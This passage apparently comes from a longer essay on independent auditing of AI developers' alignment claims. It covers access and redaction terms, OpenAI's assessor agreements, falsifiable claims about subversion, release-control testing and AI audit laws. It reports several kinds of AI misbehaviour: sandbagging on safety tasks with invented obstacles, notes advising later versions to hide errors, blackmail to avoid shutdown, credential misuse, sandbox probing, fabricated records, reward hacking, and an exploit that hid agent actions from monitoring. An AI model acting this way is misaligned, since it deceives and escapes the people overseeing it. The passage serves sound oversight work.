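The three researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company, and never received a written explanation of what they had supposedly mishandled. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt. Korbak, whom OpenAI had assigned to work with METR, calls disappearing messages a basic security practice. Wang says the company told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked for that access to be removed nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the press.

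Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right. The effect on audits depends partly on what OpenAI's remaining staff believe. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, and he wants clear rules on how employees may deal with auditors. A list of authorised staff gives the people on it a clear rule, but doesn't help an employee who knows something important and isn't listed.

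### Who controls the report

Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been privately seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still doing so on 5 October. One person said that by 8 October Anthropic's position appeared to have shifted in some of its talks.

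Both companies disputed the description, at least in part. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve full texts. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

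Evaluators had set out their own minimum conditions in September, in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. The signatories asked for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation.

The most damaging power a developer can have is to decide whether a report appears. Suppose the office agent exceeds its permissions in 2% of sessions, twice the developer's stated limit. An auditor samples 200 sessions and passes the agent if fewer than 1% contain a breach. The agent has about a 9% chance of passing by luck. If the developer commissions three such audits and can publish whichever it likes, it has about a 24% chance of getting at least one pass to publish. Even if every auditor is honest and competent, a reader who doesn't know how many audits took place can't interpret the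 one that was published. In METR's pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies could even have withdrawn partway through.

Redaction is easier to justify. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood found an exploit that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring. Publishing the method before OpenAI had fixed the problem would have been reckless. But someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be what an outsider needs to judge the risk.

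Readers can't check the passages a developer redacts, so it matters whether the auditor may comment on them. METR (2025), an outside organization, saw both the full and the redacted versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk and told readers in its review that the redactions were justified on balance.

In the July pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, and METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions but expected more transparency in future. Those terms were stricter than the standard practice OpenAI described to Reuters.

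Anthropic has since set both access and publication rights by tier. At the lowest tier, evaluators such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need approval to publish. Middle-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval. The top tier, where METR was the only evaluator in October, adds access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted contents.

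An auditor's right to challenge redactions is of little use when the developer leaves evidence out of the draft altogether. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk* (2026), METR assessed another Anthropic risk report and found no specific redactions to comment on. But Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that it only summarised, and METR did not review whether leaving out the underlying material was appropriate.

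### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Transluce, Apollo Research and METR evaluate AI systems for safety risks, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. OpenAI called all four independent assessors, but the terms of their agreements differ a great deal.

| Term | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
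|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | Length not announced | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Length not announced |
| Scope | Four agreed claims about whether models covertly work against their developers | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
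| Access | Selected models, training data, records and approved staff | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Selected models, tests, results, safety documents and approved staff | Models' internal workings |
| Publication and redaction | Two public reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI's general practice is to redact confidential information | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI | Goodfire will publish lessons as work proceeds |
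| Main audience | The public and OpenAI's board committee | OpenAI's board committee, with public reporting planned in general terms | OpenAI's board committee, and the public for released models | OpenAI's researchers |
| Payment | Paid | No fee | No fee | Paid |

The Safety and Security Committee oversees these matters for the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Infobae reports that it can read the full reports and talk directly to the assessors. This is a useful protection because the assessors can reach the committee without going through the managers whose work they are examining.

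Apollo's work comes closest to an audit that outsiders can use. Apollo and OpenAI agreed on the claims, which is normal, but Apollo runs its own tests, reports to the public and has no power to change the models. Its weak point is access to evidence, because OpenAI can limit the models and periods Apollo examines and can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. If Apollo found no attempted subversion in the records it saw, it couldn't extend that conclusion to internal use it wasn't allowed to examine.

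METR has a smaller area to examine but more freedom within it. Within the chosen training run, it sets its own priorities and decides what to search for, so its findings should amount to an audit of that run if they reach the public in a usable form. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring systems but haven't settled its scope.

Transluce is examining whether a control, OpenAI's alignment testing, is good enough. For released models, this could become a public audit of the control's design. But the public won't learn the results for models used only inside OpenAI, so that part resembles internal audit, no matter how independent Transluce is.

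Goodfire's work is best described as advice, or perhaps engineering help. Its researchers will help OpenAI debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment, and will mainly write for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests that the firm values its independence. Even so, if Goodfire later audited a training run it had helped to debug, it would be reviewing its own work. Goodfire's help may well improve OpenAI's models more than the other three projects do, but a customer shouldn't count it as independent assurance.

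### Whether this is employee-like access

Critics say that the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz points to the short pilots, the lack of access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and the limits on whom assessors can talk to. He also notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. I think this last complaint is the most serious, because outsiders have the least evidence on whether a control operated. Transluce's planned 2027 work on how test results inform release decisions would address part of it.

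Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, finds the METR project extremely narrow but considers the collaborations reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a first step. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the METR project's scope was "less expansive" than in METR's own assessment proposal. All three dismissed researchers see the announcement as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Balesni says that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all, given what Altman had already promised.

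Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what assessors investigate, or let it set different terms for each of them. This is partly too strict, because auditors and clients ordinarily agree on a subject, and a six-week review of tests needs different access from a four-month search for subversion. The magazine has a stronger objection, which is that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the assessment teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. OpenAI does not need either power to agree on a subject with its assessors.

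OpenAI says the limits balance deep access against security, confidentiality, oversight and the integrity of the assessments. It says it wrote the protocols with input from the assessors, and that the industry has not yet standardised embedded assessment. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord and described it as a first phase, with longer engagements to come.

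Companies have some reason to fear leaks, because an evaluator who learns how one company trains its models may be working at a rival the following month. People familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that the companies had discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators from being embedded at two developers at once. But staff are less likely to speak frankly with a colleague watching, and limiting each evaluator to one developer at a time would quickly use up the scarce supply of auditors.

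Developers and auditors can also reduce the risk by restricting who sees sensitive information. Anthropic walls off METR's embedded team from the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which confines information to an internal silo. Such arrangements depend on people keeping their agreements, so a developer may still want to withhold its most valuable designs, as Anthropic does with its architecture. But Anthropic has still let METR talk to staff broadly and publish without a veto, which makes it harder to argue that a company must choose whom its auditors may interview to protect its trade secrets.

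## Turning an alignment objective into claims that can be shown false

A good contract gives the auditor evidence, but the auditor also needs a claim that the evidence could contradict. "The model is aligned" is not such a claim. If the auditor finds that the model deleted a file it should not have touched, the developer can answer that the model is aligned overall, that the deletion was a mistake and not a sign of bad intentions, or that nobody uses the model that way any more. Any of these answers might be true, because nobody specified beforehand which systems, situations and failures the claim covered.

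The auditor replaces the alignment objective with narrower claims that can be shown false. For each claim, the auditor must specify the system, the setting in which it runs, the behaviour, how much of that behaviour is too much, and the period the claim covers.

The setting is the part of a claim that people most easily forget. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to be sure test results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models as simulated research assistants inside an AI company, looking for sabotage of safety research. Their results apply to those models in that role and are weak evidence about whether the same models would overstep their permissions in an accountant's office.

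### Where the objectives come from

Auditors rarely have to invent an objective, because developers publish many. Behaviour specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, describe how a model should act. Safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, mostly make claims about what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. Safety cases are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

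System cards, which developers publish alongside new models, are often the most convenient source because they already contain test results. OpenAI says its GPT-6.2 cards cover agents that bypass explicit denials, mislead users about obstacles, exceed their permissions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. An auditor could turn that list into claims fairly quickly, but the test results come from environments that OpenAI designed to bring out misbehaviour it already knew about.

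A developer can meet the text of an objective and still miss its aim if the objective relies on vague words like "appropriate" or on comparisons with other models. In December 2025 Apollo Research's *Scheming research* described GPT-5.2's capability and propensity for scheming as "broadly comparable to other recent frontier models". Apollo also judged that the model was unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming, so its finding didn't rest on the comparison alone. But if a developer made "comparable to recent models" its objective, every release could pass even if the rate of misbehaviour rose by 10% each time, and after eight releases the rate would have more than doubled.

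Objectives about a model's motives are also hard to show false. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recounts that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. According to a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic then told Congress in a letter that such incidents were best understood as a result of misconfigured tests and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back. The three cases refute the claim that models do not enter systems outside the test, but they might not refute the claim that models have no misaligned goals.

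Calvin also says that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", a supplement to its scaling policy, contains nothing binding on internal deployment. A company could comply with such a document while the models its own staff use misbehave. He adds that the third version of the scaling policy no longer includes commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. An auditor who used only the current version could then report full compliance for conduct that would have broken the previous one. Companies have good reasons to revise policies in such a fast-changing field, but the auditor should record which version applied on which date and tell readers about any change that affects the result.

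### A coding agent and its permissions

Suppose a developer publishes the claim "Our coding agent exceeds its permissions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 internal tasks." The developer's employees use the agent to write, test and repair the company's own software. An outside auditor could realistically check this claim because employees' sessions are not customer data.

The claim sounds precise, but two honest auditors could still reach very different answers. Before opening any records, they would need definitions like these:

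| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4 of the agent, with its usual tools, standing instructions and monitoring |
| Task | Everything the agent does, including through other agents it starts, from an employee's instruction until it gives its final reply or the employee stops it |
| Breach | An attempt at an action that neither the instruction nor the company's written permissions allow, whether or not it succeeds and whatever the agent's reason |
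| Serious breach | A breach in which the agent weakens monitoring or access controls, uses someone else's credentials, reaches a system outside the company, destroys data beyond recovery or conceals what it did |
| Population | All 1 million tasks that employees gave the agent during the period, excluding tests |
| Period | 1 April to 30 June |

Under these definitions, the claim is false if 100 or more of the million tasks contain a breach.

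The result can depend on how the developer defines a task. If 400 of a million tasks each contain one breach, the rate is 1 in 2,500, four times the limit. But if the agent runs 50 commands per task and the developer counts each command as a task, the rate falls to 1 in 125,000 and the developer passes easily. The developer could also improve its figures by leaving out tasks that employees stopped early, since people are likely to stop an agent when it does something alarming.

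The definition of a breach ignores motive because auditors can't observe motive reliably. It would cover the real case in which an agent disabled security alerts after misreading an instruction about Slack messages. It would also cover attempts that access controls block, because the claim is about the agent, and strong controls could otherwise make a badly behaved agent look well behaved. The drawback is that harmless overreach also counts, such as correcting a typo in a file nobody mentioned, and the developer might fairly object to that.

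That is one reason to count serious breaches separately. The definition of a serious breach draws on real behaviour. OpenAI's automated auditing has found models using other people's credentials, trying to cross the boundaries of their sandbox (the isolated environment they run in) to recover lost data, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. The fictional developer's claim sets no limit on severity, so it would hold even if 99 tasks contained breaches and all 99 were serious. The auditor therefore adds a second claim, that there were no serious breaches during the period.

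### Whether the test measures the thing named

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its name suggests. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan relays Anthropic's example of using refusal rates to measure safety in conversations about suicide. A model that refused every such conversation would score very well but fail people who needed help.

Tests of capability can go wrong in the same way. METR measured GPT-5.4's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports a first estimate of about 13 hours. When people reviewed the successes, they found that some came from reward hacking, in which the model gets credit by exploiting a shortcut in the task or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell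 to about 6 hours. Nobody could have seen from the scores alone that the first estimate partly measured how well the model could exploit such shortcuts.

The auditor of the coding agent faces a similar problem with the developer's monitor, because counting its alerts can undercount breaches. Suppose the monitor correctly flagged 80 of the million tasks, which is under the limit. If it catches only 60% of the tasks with breaches, the real number is about 133 and the claim is false. Before relying on the alerts, the auditor has to find out what share of breaches the monitor misses.

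### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research's assessment of OpenAI, on the contract terms described earlier, tried to write claims of this kind. *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines a scheming AI as one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Because people use "scheming" for many things, Apollo narrowed the subject to subversion, which is any attempt by a model to undermine the mechanisms that align and control it or its successors. Apollo argued that developers can't safely continue unless they can make four claims about subversion.

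Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that the OpenAI project would examine the same four areas. The claims, in the wording of the November announcements, are roughly:

1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
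4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

To refute the claim about training, Apollo would look for exercises in which subversion earned the model a higher reward than honest work, such as a coding exercise whose scorer gave full marks to a program that switched off the safety check. According to UA.News, Apollo will get relevant code and datasets, as well as rewards and available reasoning from training runs, and can question intermediate versions of the models. Apollo has argued separately that testing only the finished model will not be enough to assess scheming.

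OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. The notes show that something like subversion occurred in training, but not that training rewarded it. To establish that, Apollo would have to compare the rewards for similar attempts with and without the notes. Even if Apollo found no exercise that rewarded subversion, a model could still have learned from many ordinary exercises that oversight tends to get in the way of finishing a task.

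One clear instance of subversion in a fair test would show that the claim about evaluations and red teaming is false, but people will disagree about what counts as fair. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute complained that many scheming tests relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* In an Anthropic study, models threatened to blackmail a fictional user who planned to shut them down, but the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and closed off other options. They defend such tests as a way to find out what a model will do under specific circumstances. That seems right, but the tests don't measure how likely the behaviour is in ordinary use. Apollo Research concedes that capability and propensity are hard to separate in its own suite's results. Apollo and OpenAI could avoid much of this disagreement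 by agreeing beforehand how hard a test may push the model, and by running a matched version without the push.

If tests elicit no subversion, the model may have recognised that it was being tested. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo measured scheming through "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information. They trained the o3 model to reason about rules against scheming, and its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the models often noticed they were in a test, and that the researchers showed noticing itself reduced scheming. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests. Apollo's October wording was that tests should suggest the model has no propensity for subversion.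 The November wording, that tests do not elicit subversion, is easier to check but further from what a customer wants to know.

The claim about internal use has a threshold of zero, so a single attempt would refute it. Whether it has been refuted therefore depends on what counts as an attempt. The agent that switched off security alerts undermined a control, but apparently because it misunderstood its instructions. That would count as a serious breach for the fictional coding agent, but Apollo probably wouldn't count it as attempted subversion, since attempting to subvert something suggests a purpose. Apollo could help readers by publishing borderline cases and its reasons for excluding them.

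Internal use can reveal failures that tests miss. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks produced new failures that the company's existing tests had not caught, and that the company suspended access. If Apollo finds no attempts, some may still have occurred where it lacked access or in sessions that the monitors did not flag.

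The claim about reasoning would be false if a model subverted its developer and left no sign of it in its written reasoning. OpenAI may already have seen something close to this. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's finding that its model Astra abandoned working solutions on safety tasks and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. On otherwise matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the hidden scoring items when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capabilities work. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

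Whether this refutes the claim again depends on motive. Marcus Williams, who writes as one of the people who did the work, says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks a simpler explanation is that Astra finds the tasks suspect but doesn't want to refuse openly. If so, there may have been no subversive reasoning to detect. The Astra sessions would refute a claim that doesn't depend on motive, such as the claim that monitors would flag any behaviour that covertly slows safety research.

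In October, Apollo claimed that subversive reasoning "would be detected", but by November it claimed only that such reasoning was "detectable". The later claim is weaker, because reasoning can be detectable in a log that nobody reads. Apollo can test either claim only on subversion it has planted or found some other way, so a good result doesn't show whether subversion that nobody knows about would be caught.

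### How a safety case joins the claims

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketched how a developer might argue that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through scheming. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as an aspiration and conceded that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

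Apollo's claims could support an argument whose top-level claim is that a company can use a certain model internally with little risk of catastrophic subversion. The claims about training and tests give reasons to think the model isn't inclined to subvert anything, and the claim about internal use adds the model's record so far. The claim about reasoning supports all of these, because people reviewing training, tests and internal use rely heavily on what the model writes as it works. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that effective monitoring depends on how reliably monitors can spot unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

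Suppose a review of training, a set of tests and the monitoring of internal use would each miss a subversive model 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three will miss it 1 time in 1,000. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the model's written reasoning hides its intentions, and that every check fails when it does. The chance of missing the model is then about 5%, roughly 50 times higher. Real checks would probably do better, since reviewers can also look at the model's actions, but a fourth check that relies on the same reasoning would hardly help.

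Several results can also be undermined at once if they all assume that the model is unaware of being tested. OpenAI says such awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. Isolation of the test environment is another shared assumption. After Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed incidents in outside test environments, the testing company Irregular said its customers' disclosures traced back to the same underlying issue in one evaluation scenario, according to SC Media. An issue like this could have made two developers' safety cases fail together even if they looked independent.

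An auditor can guard against this by listing the assumptions under every claim and testing the shared ones first.

### Who chooses the criteria and thresholds

Developers have a reasonable case for choosing what an audit measures. They know their systems best, and an auditor who sets release limits helps govern the product. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* also describes its independent lab work as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, defended the November agreements as giving access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes both Ahmad and Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that the assessors' access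 has "very narrow scopes".

METR's case supports the objection. Its October proposal tried to develop a comprehensive way to understand the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). At OpenAI, METR can set priorities only within one training run, so it can't prioritize a different run.

A developer that chooses both the claim and the threshold can choose something it already knows to be true. If the coding agent's developer had private figures showing 60 breaches per million tasks, it could announce a limit of 100 per million with little risk, and say nothing about serious breaches. But letting the auditor choose freely would be no better, because the auditor could pick a threshold after seeing the results.

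A sensible division of responsibility would let the developer set the public claim and its threshold, since customers rely on them, and give the auditor the final say on definitions, tests and additional claims. The developer and auditor should put all of this in writing before the auditor opens the records. The auditor can publish the definitions but should keep the test tasks secret. Brundage and colleagues want audit criteria protected against gaming, and Apollo Research warned in 2023 that developers might overfit to audits.

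There is no accepted standard for settling disagreements about alignment claims. OpenAI's playbook asks evaluators to state which claim a test supports, but it covers claims about capabilities, safeguards and comparisons between models. A footnote leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment.

### Whether an audit may find the objective inadequate

Some people would say that an auditor should check whether the developer met its objective without judging the objective itself, because the developer's management or legislators should decide how much risk to accept. If auditors could fail a company for not sharing their preferences, two companies with identical agents might get opposite results. But if auditors can never criticise an objective, a developer can pass every audit by choosing objectives that are easy to meet.

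An auditor can judge an objective inadequate by comparing it with a standard someone else has set, such as the regulations and industry practice that Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover. The auditor should report this finding separately from the conclusion on whether the developer met its objective. The auditor shouldn't write a replacement objective, for the same reasons that auditors generally stay out of governance.

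Where no outside standard exists, the auditor can still calculate how many breaches the objective would allow. If the objective is breaches in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks, an agent that performs a million tasks a quarter could have breaches in 99 of them, or slightly more than one a day, and still meet it. If employees start giving the agent ten times as much work, the limit rises to 999. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether that is acceptable, but the board and anyone else relying on the claim should see those numbers next to the word "met".

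## Checking documents, decisions and controls, as most audit laws require

An auditor can check some claims without running the model. Suppose the developer of the coding agent also promises, in its published safety framework, to complete an alignment review before every release, whether to customers or to its own staff. This is a claim about a control, and auditors in other fields have checked such claims for decades. Lawmakers who want audits of AI companies have mostly asked for this kind of checking.

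### How an auditor tests a control

Suppose the developer's rule requires three steps before engineers may release a version. Safety staff run a fixed set of 500 tests on the version that is about to ship. A reviewer who took no part in training that version reads the results and writes a report. The head of safety then signs the report. The company made 120 releases last year, counting small updates.

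The auditor begins by reading the rule, its earlier versions and the record of who approved each change. This reading alone may show that the rule lets a vice-president waive the review for an "urgent fix" without defining "urgent", or that it leaves unclear whether a change to the agent's standing instructions counts as a release.

The auditor then does a walkthrough, following one release from the first request to the launch and looking at each record and screen with the people who used them. For example, an engineer might open the launch page and the auditor might see that the button works with or without the signature that the written rule requires. One case can't establish how often people follow the rule, but the auditor learns how the process runs in practice and which records to ask for later.

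The auditor can then judge the design by asking whether the review would stop a badly behaved version if everyone followed the rule exactly. A review that starts after managers have promised customers a date may come too late to stop anything. A review also wouldn't help much if engineers could retrain the model after the sign-off, or if the tests left out a failure that users had already reported. If the design can't work, there is little point in checking whether people followed it.

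To find out whether staff did the reviews all year, the auditor samples releases from the whole period and examines the file for each. A sample from one quiet month could miss skipped reviews, because staff are most likely to skip them in the busy weeks before a big launch.

A complete file proves only that someone recorded a review, so for a few releases the auditor repeats the control, which accountants call reperformance. Here, the auditor rescores the saved transcripts of the 500 tests without looking at the original scores.

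Interviews help the auditor interpret the records. The auditor asks the engineer, the reviewer and the head of safety separately what happens when a review isn't finished on launch day, and compares their answers with each other and with the logs. If the reviewer describes two days of careful reading, but the logs show she had the results open for eleven minutes, the auditor has a discrepancy to investigate. Interviews are weak evidence on their own, since people tend to describe what they are supposed to do. But interviews may be the only way to learn about a decision that nobody wrote down.

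### A year of releases

The auditor takes the list of 120 releases from the computer system that deploys the model. It would be a mistake to take it from the safety team's folder of reviews, because a release that nobody reviewed wouldn't be in there. The auditor then draws 30 releases at random and finds this:

| What the file contains | Releases | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| A review of the right version, with a signature from before the release | 25 | Staff followed the rule, as far as the file can establish |
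| A signature from two days after the release in one case, and nine days in the other | 2 | Staff did the review, but it could not have stopped the release |
| A review of an earlier version of the model | 1 | Nobody reviewed the model that shipped |
| A signed report but no test results, though the reviewer remembers running the tests | 1 | The auditor can't tell, and counts an exception unless computer logs settle it |
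| No review, because the team thought the change was a minor fix | 1 | The developer broke its promise, and other teams may read "release" the same way |

Five exceptions in 30 releases is 17%, so if the sample is typical, about 20 of the year's 120 releases had exceptions. The auditor also needs to know why each exception happened. Suppose the auditor pulls all 14 releases labelled "minor fix" and finds that nine had no review. Nine missing reviews suggest that staff have an unwritten exemption for minor fixes, whereas one could have been an oversight. If so, the developer's published promise has been misleading people all year.

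A clean sample wouldn't have proved that the developer kept its promise either, because it promised a review before *every* release. If just one of the 120 releases lacked a review, a random sample of 30 would miss it three times out of four. Even if ten lacked one, the sample would miss all ten about 5% of the time. To check a promise like this, the auditor should use a computer to match all 120 releases against the signed reviews, and sample only for questions that require a person to read the file.

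The auditor also rescores the tests for five of the 25 releases that looked fine. For one of them, the original report recorded four failures in 500 tests, but the auditor counts seven. The developer's limit is five, so it should have blocked the release, even though the paperwork was in order.

On this evidence, the auditor would have to conclude that the developer did not keep its promise. If all 120 releases had passed every check, the auditor could have concluded that the developer kept it. Neither conclusion would show that the promise was enough. For example, the developer of the office agent ran all its release tests and still sold an agent that broke its stated limit.

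### *The Audit Society*

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, wrote the best-known critique of this kind of auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997). The book is mainly about Britain, where auditing had spread since the 1980s from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Judging all that medicine and teaching directly would have cost too much and required expertise the auditors lacked, so they checked whether each organisation had a system for controlling its own quality. Power called this the "control of control".

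He argued that the organisations then adapted by producing records and targets that auditors could check. The audits reassured people, but it was hard to say whether patients or students were any better off. Sometimes staff kept the audit paperwork separate from their real work, and sometimes they changed the work to make it easier to audit.

The same could easily happen with AI developers. Inspecting a review file is cheaper than investigating how a model behaves, and two auditors are more likely to agree about a missing signature than about whether a model attempted subversion. A developer that knows its auditors count signatures can also make sure every file is signed, even if the reviewer spends only eleven minutes on each.

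AI auditors, however, have less reason than Power's hospital inspectors to avoid measuring results. An auditor with access to a model can give it the same task a thousand times and count the failures, whereas nobody can send the same patient through the same hospital a thousand times. This provides some direct evidence about results with fairly little effort, though it doesn't settle how the model will behave in other situations.

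Defenders of control audits can rightly argue that auditors should check controls before results, because nobody should trust a result without first trusting the process behind it. Suppose the developer publishes a failure rate of 0.8%. If staff ran the tests on an earlier version, as they did for one of the 30 releases, the figure describes a different model. If engineers can delete failed runs without anyone noticing, the figure may not be accurate for any version. But this argument doesn't justify checking only the controls.

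### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

Companies can already get their AI controls certified. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to manage its work on AI. Among other things, the organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself, have senior managers review the results and correct what goes wrong. An outside certification body first examines the documents and then checks whether the organisation follows them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

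The certificate attests that the management system met the standard's requirements for the activities in its stated scope. The organisation sets its own AI objectives and can leave out controls on the standard's list if it justifies doing so. Nobody has to establish that any particular model is honest or stays within its permissions. A hospital could reasonably take the certificate as a sign that the office agent's developer runs an orderly operation, but it wouldn't learn how often the agent exceeds its permissions.

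### What each law tests

Lawmakers can make a developer publish documents, have someone check its controls, or have someone check how its models behave. The table sorts the main rules and proposals into these three broad groups. Many apply only above a certain amount of computing power, measured by the number of mathematical operations used to train a model.

| Rule | Status and dates | Who must comply | What it tests |
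|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million | Documents and controls |
| California SB 53 | Law; in effect since 1 January 2026 | For the main duties, the same group | Documents; no outside audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much the same group | Documents; no outside audit |
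| California SB 813 | Bill, as introduced in 2025 | Developers that choose to seek certification | Controls, and outcomes if the certifying body's plan includes them |
| California AB 1405 | Bill, as introduced in 2025 | AI auditors | The auditors' registration and conduct |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Law; these duties have applied since 2 August 2025 | Providers that offer such models in the EU, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk" | Documents and the provider's own model tests; the European Commission may test a model itself |
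| EU general-purpose AI code of practice | Voluntary; published July 2025 | Developers that sign it | Documents and controls, with some outside testing of models |
| White House accord | Voluntary; signed 29 September 2026 | The six companies that signed | Controls |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress, introduced 23 July 2026 | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations | Controls, and whether they reduce catastrophic risk enough |

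Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) distinguishes the disclosure that California, New York and parts of the EU's AI Act require from the independent verification that Illinois has added. California requires its largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. But it doesn't require anyone outside the company to check that they do, so the state may learn of a breach only from a whistleblower or after an accident.

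In California, SB 813 would let private bodies certify developers, who would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm their systems caused. Each body would propose its own plan for judging whether a developer had kept risks acceptable, so customers would have to read the plan to know what a certificate meant. AB 1405 would make AI auditors register with the state and give the public a way to report misconduct, which could help customers spot bad auditors. It wouldn't require developers to hire a good auditor.

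The EU comes closer to testing behaviour. Under the AI Act, providers of models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Signatories of the code of practice also agree to bring in independent evaluators, except in some cases, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. These evaluations provide evidence about outcomes, but the evaluators don't have to conclude whether the model met a particular alignment objective.

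The White House accord has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies could satisfy all of that with an audit that never examined a model's behaviour.

### Illinois

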